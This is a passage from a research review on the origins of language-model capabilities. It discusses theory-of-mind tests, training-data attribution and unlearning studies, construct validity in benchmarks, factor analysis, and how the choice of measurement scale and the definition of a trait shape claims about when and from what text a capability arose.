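Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern from how people use the word "thinks". People tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it is doubtful or false, and "knows" it when it is true. To test whether the verb affects the answers, they calculated the average difference in activations between "thinks" and "goes to get" passages in the instruction-tuned 7-billion-weight model. Adding this difference to "goes to get" passages raised false-belief accuracy and lowered true-belief accuracy. Subtracting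 it from "thinks" passages had the opposite effect.

This is good evidence that the verb makes the model more likely to answer with the original place. It doesn't show that the model has no grasp of beliefs, since the verb affects people's answers in a similar way.

### Tracking what happened

A reader presumably has to follow the story's basic events to work out where David believes the wine is. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tests whether models learn to follow events before they learn to infer beliefs. It evaluates four Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and the three smaller OLMo 2 models on the same 192 passages. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, and these OLMo 2 models on 3.9 to 5 trillion.

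Every Pythia model and the smallest OLMo 2 model stayed at about chance on the belief passages, while the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved late in pretraining. Rivière and colleagues conclude that a model needs both enough parameters and enough training. The comparison between families is only suggestive, because Pythia and OLMo 2 also differ in their data and design. The late improvement within the OLMo 2 runs is better evidence that the amount of training matters.

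The two teams give different impressions of when the 7-billion-weight model improved. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figure of 300 billion tokens is less than a tenth of the way through pretraining, so it is hard to call the improvement late. The choice of checkpoints may explain part of the difference, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues spaced theirs evenly, while Rivière and colleagues took many from early in training and few from the end.

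Near the end of the 13-billion-weight model's pretraining, accuracy rose suddenly on false-belief passages with "goes to get" and fell suddenly on true-belief passages with "thinks". A general shift towards naming the original place would produce both changes. Such a shift can't be the whole explanation, because the finished model responds to what David saw. But a researcher who tested only false beliefs could easily mistake the shift for a new ability.

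#### Questions about Marta and the wine

Rivière and colleagues also changed the last sentence to ask about Marta. She moved the wine herself, so the right answer is always the fridge. But when the sentence began "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-weight model favoured the garage. That preference was stronger when David hadn't seen the move, which should make no difference to what Marta believes.

They then wrote 768 passages that ended with a factual question about the story:

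- where the object was at the start;
- where it was at the end;
- who put it in the first place;
- who moved it to the second.

The 13-billion-parameter model learned to answer the questions about location earlier and more accurately than the questions about belief. We would expect this order if following the events is a step towards following beliefs.

The questions about people are harder to interpret. The model could say that Marta had moved the wine to the fridge, but it also tended to say that she had put it in the garage, although David had put it there. Rewording the questions made no difference. Rivière and colleagues count the answers about who moved the object as a success, but a model that always answers "Marta" would also get those right. The answers give little reason to believe that the model keeps track of who did what.

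Strangely, a model could often predict where David will look without being able to say that he put the wine there. It may not work out his belief from the events, or it may have the information but be unable to use it to complete a sentence like "The person who put the wine in the garage was". To help decide between these explanations, researchers could change the model's internal record of who did what, if it has one, and see whether its prediction about David changes.

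### Tracing SocialIQA to its training text

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which pretraining text supports social reasoning in OLMo 3 7B. The model's pretraining data, Dolma 3, contains about 1.26 billion different documents. A classifier sorted most of them into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics, such as Literature or Health, and 24 formats, such as News Article or Q&A Forum. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, for a total of 5.68 million.

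They scored each document d against each test question q:

s(d, q) = Σₖ gₖ(d) · gₖ(q)

Here gₖ(d) is the gradient of the loss on the document for part k of the network, compressed and scaled to length 1, and gₖ(q) is the same for the question. A positive score means training on the document should also help with the question. Scores for single documents are noisy, so the researchers averaged them over all the questions in a test and all the sampled documents in a bin. They then expressed each bin's average in standard deviations from the mean across bins.

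They did this for four multiple-choice tests, chosen to separate the subject from the type of ability (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics):

| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA | MMLU Social Sciences |
| STEM | ARC-Challenge | MMLU STEM |

SocialIQA benefited from different bins than the other three tests. Those three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other, and technical documentation was the most helpful format for each. SocialIQA's correlations with them were only 0.06 to 0.22. Its most helpful bin was Literature in the Customer Support format, at 16 standard deviations above the mean, but that bin was below the mean for all the other tests.

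#### What the contrast shows

Matlin and colleagues conclude that social and STEM reasoning draw on different parts of the training data. They also found a wider gap between social and STEM topics on the reasoning tests than on the knowledge tests.

But the two-by-two design doesn't rule out another explanation. SocialIQA has a correlation of 0.06 with MMLU Social Sciences, which shares its subject, and only 0.22 with ARC-Challenge, which also tests reasoning, so neither the subject nor the type of ability seems to determine on its own which text helps. The cause may be the combination of social content and reasoning, or it may be something else about SocialIQA. Its questions are about everyday situations and come from crowd workers, while the other three tests use exam-style questions. A second test of social reasoning, written in the style of an exam, would help distinguish these explanations.

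The most helpful bin also may not have contributed most of the ability, because the scores are averages per document. According to the paper's first version, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), the bin mostly contains short, conversational questions and answers like those a book club might produce. It has only about 34,000 documents in all of Dolma 3, whereas Literature in the Creative Writing format has 10.7 million. A bin with a much lower score could therefore easily have contributed more in total.

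#### Making the model forget

To test the scores, the researchers used unlearning, which trains a finished model to predict chosen documents worse while trying to preserve its other abilities. For each topic, they trained one copy of the base model to unlearn the 200 documents with the highest scores for a test, and a comparison copy to unlearn documents picked at random from the same topic. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the team's data site, gives the number of random documents as 1,000, so the comparison copy had five times as many documents to unlearn.

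They ran 72 such pairs for each test. Forgetting the high-scoring documents lowered the SocialIQA score by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than forgetting the random ones. The difference was 0.2 points on each of the MMLU tests, and on ARC-Challenge forgetting the random documents lowered the score slightly more.

This is only a partial test of where the ability came from. The researchers chose documents whose gradients point the same way as those of SocialIQA questions. Unlearning pushes the weights in the opposite direction, so it may well lower the model's SocialIQA score even if the model originally learned the ability from other text. The result wasn't guaranteed, as ARC-Challenge shows. Still, retraining without the documents, as Lee and colleagues did for arithmetic, would be stronger evidence.

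HCAI-Lab reports that the team also repeated the causal test on two other models with public training data, Comma and DCLM. But the full analysis covers only OLMo 3 and Dolma 3, and the team says it is an open question whether the results generalise to other model families. The prominence of book-club conversations may therefore be specific to this model and its data.

### Would another test point to the same text?

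These results concern social reasoning only to the extent that SocialIQA measures it. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains 38,000 questions about everyday situations. In one, Jordan wants to tell Tracy a secret and leans towards her. The question is why Jordan does this, and the right answer is to make sure that nobody else can hear. A model can answer this if it knows how people usually tell secrets. Nobody in the story believes anything false, so the question doesn't test whether a model can keep track of a false belief.

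Even within SocialIQA, some questions ask what a person intended, some what happened to them afterwards, and some what they needed to do beforehand. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) found that GPT-3 did worst on the last kind. *ZenGen* (2026) points out that many other social tests also mix abilities, topics and question formats, which makes it hard to know what a right answer shows. *SocialArena* (2026) notes that each test usually covers only one or a few parts of social intelligence.

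Matlin and colleagues also ran their attribution method on other social tests, including ToMBench, a collection of theory-of-mind tasks, and NegotiationToM, which asks what people in a negotiation want and believe. Their lists of the 20 most helpful bins for each test make it possible to count how many bins the tests share:

| Test | Conversational or personal bins in its top 20 | Bins shared with SocialIQA | Bins shared with MMLU STEM |
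|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 10 | – | 6 |
| ToMBench | 1 | 9 | 16 |
| NegotiationToM | 2 | 7 | 14 |

Both theory-of-mind tests share about twice as many bins with a test of STEM knowledge as with SocialIQA. If the researchers had used ToMBench to define social reasoning, they would have traced it mostly to documentation, legal notices and academic writing. Such text helps on so many tests that it may have little to do with social reasoning in particular. Either way, the contrast between conversational and technical text depends heavily on the choice of SocialIQA.

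Unlearning gave yet another result for ToMBench when the researchers made the model forget text about Social Life, a topic that covers family, friends and relationships. Accuracy on questions about hints, social blunders and people who don't mean what they say fell by 12 percentage points under the main scoring rule and by 24 under another. Forgetting science and technology text had almost no effect on accuracy on these questions. Yet Social Life had ranked only in the middle by attribution score, and across topics those scores didn't predict the damage from unlearning at all.

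The evidence for the drop is limited to nine measurements, three for each kind of question. Still, a direct intervention is better evidence than an attribution score that fails to predict its result, so Social Life text is the more credible source of these skills. It doesn't seem to be the source of false-belief reasoning, though, because forgetting it had no clear effect on ToMBench's simple false-belief questions, the ones closest to the story of David and Marta. Nobody has yet identified the text from which models learn to answer those questions.

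## Whether a capability name picks out one trait

SocialIQA and ToMBench both test social reasoning, but training-data attribution points to different text for each. One of them may be a bad test, or "social reasoning" may cover several abilities that models learn from different text. If it covers several, there is no single answer to which text taught it. Asking where a trait came from assumes that it is one trait. Words like "planning" and "reasoning" encourage this assumption because people first used them for human abilities. The skills that each word covers tend to go together in people, but they may not in a language model.

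Suppose a researcher averages the scores from a test of rhyming couplets and a test of block puzzles and calls the result "planning". Adding poems to the training data raises the first score, and adding puzzles raises the second, so either change raises the planning score. But if the two skills have nothing in common inside the model, neither change produced an ability to plan, and the model has two separate abilities with different origins.

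### Three accounts of what makes a test valid

Psychologists face the same problem when they design tests of reasoning or personality. They use the word "construct" for something a test is supposed to measure but nobody can observe directly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes such a test valid.

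In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour, which together form a "nomological network". For example, a theory might include the claims that people who reason well also have good working memory and that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is then valid if its scores correlate with scores for working memory but not emotional intelligence.

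Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, asked instead whether the evidence justifies what people infer from a score. On their account, the same test might be valid for choosing students for a course but not for diagnosing a learning difficulty.

In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this standard because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

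Freiesleben thinks the network account suits language models best. He argues that Borsboom's account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than just behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow abilities such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. He also rejects the conclusion that benchmarks therefore measure nothing, since words like "reasoning" still help people describe and predict what models do. He objects that Messick and Kane explain how to justify the use of a score but say little about what the construct is. Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a network.

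Freiesleben wants researchers to draw up the network before writing any tests. He suggests starting from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a leading account of human cognitive abilities. It groups narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under broad abilities such as reasoning, and places a general factor above those. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a score for each ability, and check whether the scores correlate as the theory predicts. If they don't, either the benchmarks or the theory must be wrong, and there is no simple way to tell which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. He points out that changing the network changes what "reasoning" means.

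Borsboom objects that relations alone can define few, if any, of psychology's theoretical terms. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have had to work with sparse networks of relations because they can't easily give the same people dozens of tests, but that researchers can easily give the same models more tasks.

### Does a search for origins need a real attribute?

The network account fits Freiesleben's question of how to interpret benchmark scores better than it fits questions about training, because the evidence for a network consists mostly of correlations across many models. If models that reason well also tend to have good working memory, the two abilities might share a mechanism, or larger models might just be better at both, as children with bigger feet read better because they are older. These explanations imply different accounts of how the abilities arise, but correlations between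 finished models can't distinguish them. A study of checkpoints also follows one model at a time, and a correlation across models can't appear at a particular step in one model's training.

Borsboom's account adds the missing element, something inside the model that training could have produced. Copying comes closest to meeting his standard, since disabling certain attention heads makes models worse at it. But Xu found that the heads responsible change during training, so if one attribute lasts throughout, it must be more abstract than a particular set of heads.

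The best reply is that a behaviour can have causes even if no single thing inside the model corresponds to it. Economists explain recessions without supposing that a recession is one object inside an economy. When Lee and colleagues removed worked examples from the training data, their models stopped solving the test problems. The removal caused the failure, whether or not the models had a single component for solving such problems.

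This reply is right, but it supports only claims about the tests researchers ran. To conclude that the same change would affect other tests of arithmetic, they need a reason to think those tests depend on the same thing. A shared internal attribute would be such a reason. Researchers can therefore say that a text raised accuracy on a particular test without relying on Borsboom's account, but they need something close to it to say that the text taught the model to plan.

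### How benchmark designers define what they measure

Most benchmarks would not easily meet even the weaker standards. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) selected, from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences, the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts recorded how each benchmark defined, tested and scored its subject.

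About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring. The reviewers judged that 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Of the articles, 53% gave some evidence of construct validity. Only 35% compared their results with another benchmark of something similar, which is the minimum that the network account requires. And 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

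These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The sample also ends in 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer benchmarks are better.

In 61% of cases, the designers treated their subject as a combination of several abilities. This figure matters more for questions about origins, because any one of the parts might cause a combined score to rise during training, and the score may pass a threshold at a different time from any of them. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts separately. They also recommend separate tests for skills such as following a required output format, because 21% of the benchmarks demand a format that can itself be difficult for models.

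### Dividing capabilities in advance

Measuring the parts of a capability separately requires a list of those parts. Researchers have tried to write the list before testing any models, and have also tried to extract it from test results.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents ADeLe, a method that defines 18 scales in advance. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for areas of knowledge, and two are for other things that make a question harder. Each scale has written instructions for rating how much a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. A false-belief story might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model rated 16,108 questions on these scales.

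The same scales describe models. A model's level on a scale depends on how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Suppose a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands a 4 on the second scale, where the model's level is 2. One of the two extra scales, Volume, separates long questions from deep ones. Ten easy additions scored as a single item are harder to get entirely right than one addition, but they don't require more skill at arithmetic.

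*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of ten broad abilities from CHC theory and gives each a tenth of the total score. One of these abilities, "on-the-spot reasoning", includes both planning and theory of mind, along with deduction, induction and adapting to feedback. ADeLe has a separate scale for theory of mind and none for planning. A researcher using *A Definition of AGI* might look for a common origin of planning and theory of mind, but one using ADeLe would have no reason to.

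Zhou and colleagues' results slightly support the first grouping. Knowledge scores depended mainly on a model's size, whereas scores for both logical reasoning and understanding other minds were higher in models that reason at length in writing. The two abilities may have improved together because they share something, or because both kinds of question are easier when a model writes out the steps. The study compared 15 finished models, all of them now old, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

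There is also evidence that the human categories don't fit models well. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmark results of 591 models into CHC abilities, such as quantitative knowledge and reading, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They settled on a statistical model in which one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

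### Extracting the divisions from results

Ilić and Gignac used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores on many tests go up and down together. The basic model is

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's test scores and f is a shorter list of that model's factors. L is a table of how much each score depends on each factor, and e is error.

This equation doesn't determine a unique set of factors. For any table R that has an inverse,

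Lf = (LR)(R⁻¹f)

so the factors R⁻¹f explain the scores exactly as well as f does. Suppose a model has a verbal level of 6 and a mathematical level of 10. One could equally say that it has an average level of 8 and leans towards mathematics by 4. Both descriptions predict the same scores, but "When did mathematical ability arise?" and "When did the lean towards mathematics arise?" are different questions. Researchers choose between such descriptions by adding further rules, such as a preference for factors that each affect only a few tests.

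Kearns applied factor analysis to 4,395 models and 19 tasks, and found that the result depended on how the scores were expressed. With ordinary accuracy, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns then made two changes. One was to convert each accuracy B to a scale based on

log((B − c) / (1 − B))

where c is the accuracy from guessing. The other was to include each model's size in the analysis. After both changes, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

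Kearns concludes that the single large factor was mostly a stand-in for size, and that including size removes it. But a version with the new scale and no information about size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale seems to be the main reason the single factor disappeared. The new factors predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis somewhat better than an earlier method did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Kearns does not claim that the factors cause the scores.

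The number of factors also depends on which models researchers test. The ADeLe Team point out that different studies have found one, two or three. If every model in a sample has a capability to the same degree, it explains none of the differences between them, so factor analysis can't detect it. The ability to copy a repeated pattern would probably disappear from an analysis of today's large models for this reason, even though researchers know more about its origin than about that of almost any other capability. This also weakens Freiesleben's argument that a real causal structure will produce correlations, because a structure that every model shares may produce none.

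#### Units that transfer between models

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) look for units inside the models instead. Their Master Key Hypothesis is that a capability corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, and that researchers can carry this direction over to another model. They do so in three steps:

1. They record a source model's activations with the capability switched on and off, for example with and without a request to reason step by step. The average difference gives the direction.
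2. They give both models the same questions and find a simple linear map from the source model's activations to the target's.
3. They use the map to convert the direction and add it to the target model's activations as it writes.

The target model needs no further training. Transferring step-by-step reasoning from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights to one with 7 billion raised the smaller model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 8.0% to 20.1%. Asking the smaller model to reason step by step, without the transfer, gave 17.9%.

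Results for Google's Gemma 2 models suggest that even when a direction works in two models, and so looks like a good candidate for a real unit, that unit isn't the ability to solve problems. The 2-billion-weight model solved only 13.3% of a set of school word problems, even when asked to reason step by step. Yet a direction taken from it raised the 9-billion-weight model's score from 3.0% to 60.1%. The skill can't have come from the small model, which barely has it. The direction probably acts more like an instruction to write out the steps, which the larger model already has the skill to do correctly. A direction taken from the larger model raised the small model's score only from 5.8% to 9.5%.

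Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the method to prompting and say it can't add a capability the target model lacks. They also admit their definitions are incomplete. Even so, the experiment separates two things that one name covers, the habit of writing out steps and the skill of getting them right. These could easily come from different parts of training.

### Growth and the choice of scale

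Changing the scale altered Kearns's factors, and it can also change when a capability seems to grow fastest. Suppose a model's accuracy at five equally spaced checkpoints is 1%, 10%, 40%, 80% and 98%:

| Period | Accuracy | Gain in percentage points | Success rate multiplied by | Error rate divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% to 10% | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Second | 10% to 40% | 30 | 4 | 1.5 |
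| Third | 40% to 80% | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth | 80% to 98% | 18 | 1.2 | 10 |

Growth was fastest in the third period by percentage points, in the first by success rate, and in the fourth by error rate. A researcher looking for the text that produced the fastest growth would search a different part of the training data for each measure.

Each of these scales is useful for something. A model that succeeds ten times as often gives reinforcement learning ten times as many successes to reward. If the test measures single steps of a longer task, the error rate matters most, because it limits how long a task the model can complete. No scale is a better measure than the others of how much the capability itself grew.

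Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way a temperature scale does. A small increase in a benchmark score might reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. If so, we can't say when a capability grew fastest until someone chooses a scale and justifies the choice.

On all three scales, however, each checkpoint is better than the last, and the model first gets half the questions right during the third period. A fixed threshold is therefore safer than the moment of fastest growth, provided that researchers convert the threshold whenever they convert the score. It is also safer than the halfway point between the lowest and highest scores, which in this example is 49.5% if one counts percentage points but 9.9% if one counts multiplications of the success rate.

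### The chin

A good scale doesn't help if the trait is badly chosen. The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned about this in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), criticising colleagues who divided an organism into traits and then explained each one as something natural selection had shaped for a purpose.

One of their examples was the human chin, which they regarded as the product of two growth fields, one for the part of the jaw that holds the teeth and one for the bone below. If the upper part shrinks more than the lower part as the species evolves, the lower part sticks out. On this account, the chin is a by-product of changes in the two fields and was never itself selected for, so a biologist could give a persuasive explanation of what chins are for and still be wrong.

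A model's time horizon could, like the chin, be a byproduct of other traits. Better step accuracy and error recovery would lengthen it, even if nothing in training taught skills specific to long tasks. Someone searching for the data that taught "long-horizon ability" would probably find data that correlates with the horizon, and could easily mistake it for the source of a separate skill.

Biologists had several replies. Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that asking what a structure is for had been very productive in physiology, and that biologists should try such explanations first and give them up if they fail. In 2015, James Pampush tested the chin by comparing the front of the jaw across primates. He found that its angle had changed unusually fast in the human line, which he took as evidence that selection played a role. But selection on the teeth and face around the chin could also have caused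 the fast change, so his result leaves open whether the chin is a trait of its own.

A by-product also has causes. If the chin is a by-product of two growth fields, as Gould and Lewontin argued, biologists can still ask why those fields changed at different rates. Likewise, a researcher who finds that "long-horizon ability" isn't a separate skill can still ask where step accuracy and error recovery came from.

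### Testing a division by changing the training

Lewontin had already suggested how to recognise a trait with a history of its own. He argued in 1978 that selection can shape a trait only if the trait can vary without changing too much else about the organism, a property he called quasi-independence. Later biologists, including Günter Wagner, developed similar ideas into theories of modules, which are groups of features that vary together and largely independently of other features.

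Researchers who train models can apply this test more directly than biologists can, by changing the training data and seeing which scores change. If a name picks out one trait, scores on tests of it in different formats should rise or fall together, while scores on tests of other abilities should stay about the same. This pattern should also hold across random seeds. By this standard, theory of mind looks doubtful as a single trait. When Matlin and colleagues made a model unlearn text about social life, it became worse at understanding hints, but the unlearning had no clear effect on its false-belief answers.

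One result like that isn't enough, because any damage to the model may lower scores more on a harder test. Neuropsychologists face the same problem with brain injuries, so they look for a double dissociation. Here, that would mean finding other text whose removal harms false-belief answers but leaves the understanding of hints intact. If researchers found both effects, a difference in difficulty couldn't explain them.

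The ADeLe Team instead test whether a list of abilities helps to predict success on new tasks. Their predictions do fairly well. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, both from unfamiliar tasks, their method gave the correctly answered question a higher chance of success between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the model. But they also report that the choice of list matters little, as long as one builds a predictive model from it. If several lists predict about equally well, we can't tell from prediction alone which of them divides models into traits with separate origins. Testing predictions can still rule out lists that predict badly, and it takes far less compute than retraining.

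### Starting from a rough definition

The history of science suggests that researchers can't be expected to settle their definitions before they look for causes. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how people began with only the feeling of hot and cold. They built instruments that roughly agreed with that feeling, then used the instruments to correct it. For example, a cellar can feel warm in winter and cool in summer while a thermometer shows hardly any change. Better instruments led to better theories of heat, which gave later scientists a better definition of temperature that nobody could have written at the start.

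Research on language models has begun to work the same way. Experiments on attention heads gave researchers a causal reason to separate two abilities that had both been called "in-context learning". Kangaslahti and colleagues' study of addition produced a separate training history for carrying. In both cases, a rough definition was enough to start with, and the search for causes improved it.

This process has two requirements. The first is that early definitions agree on some clear cases. Rival thermometers differed in the middle of the scale, but they all read higher in boiling water than in ice. Copying has similar clear cases. A model that reliably continues a long repeated string of random tokens can copy by almost any definition. Clear cases are harder to find for theory of mind, because a model may pass the false-belief version of a story and fail the true-belief version, and researchers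 disagree about what that means.

Second, researchers must let a result count against the original definition. Suppose someone claims that reinforcement learning teaches planning, finds no improvement on puzzles, and then redefines planning as whatever did improve. The new definition may be better, but the original claim still failed. Testing the new definition requires another training run, or at least tasks that played no part in choosing it.
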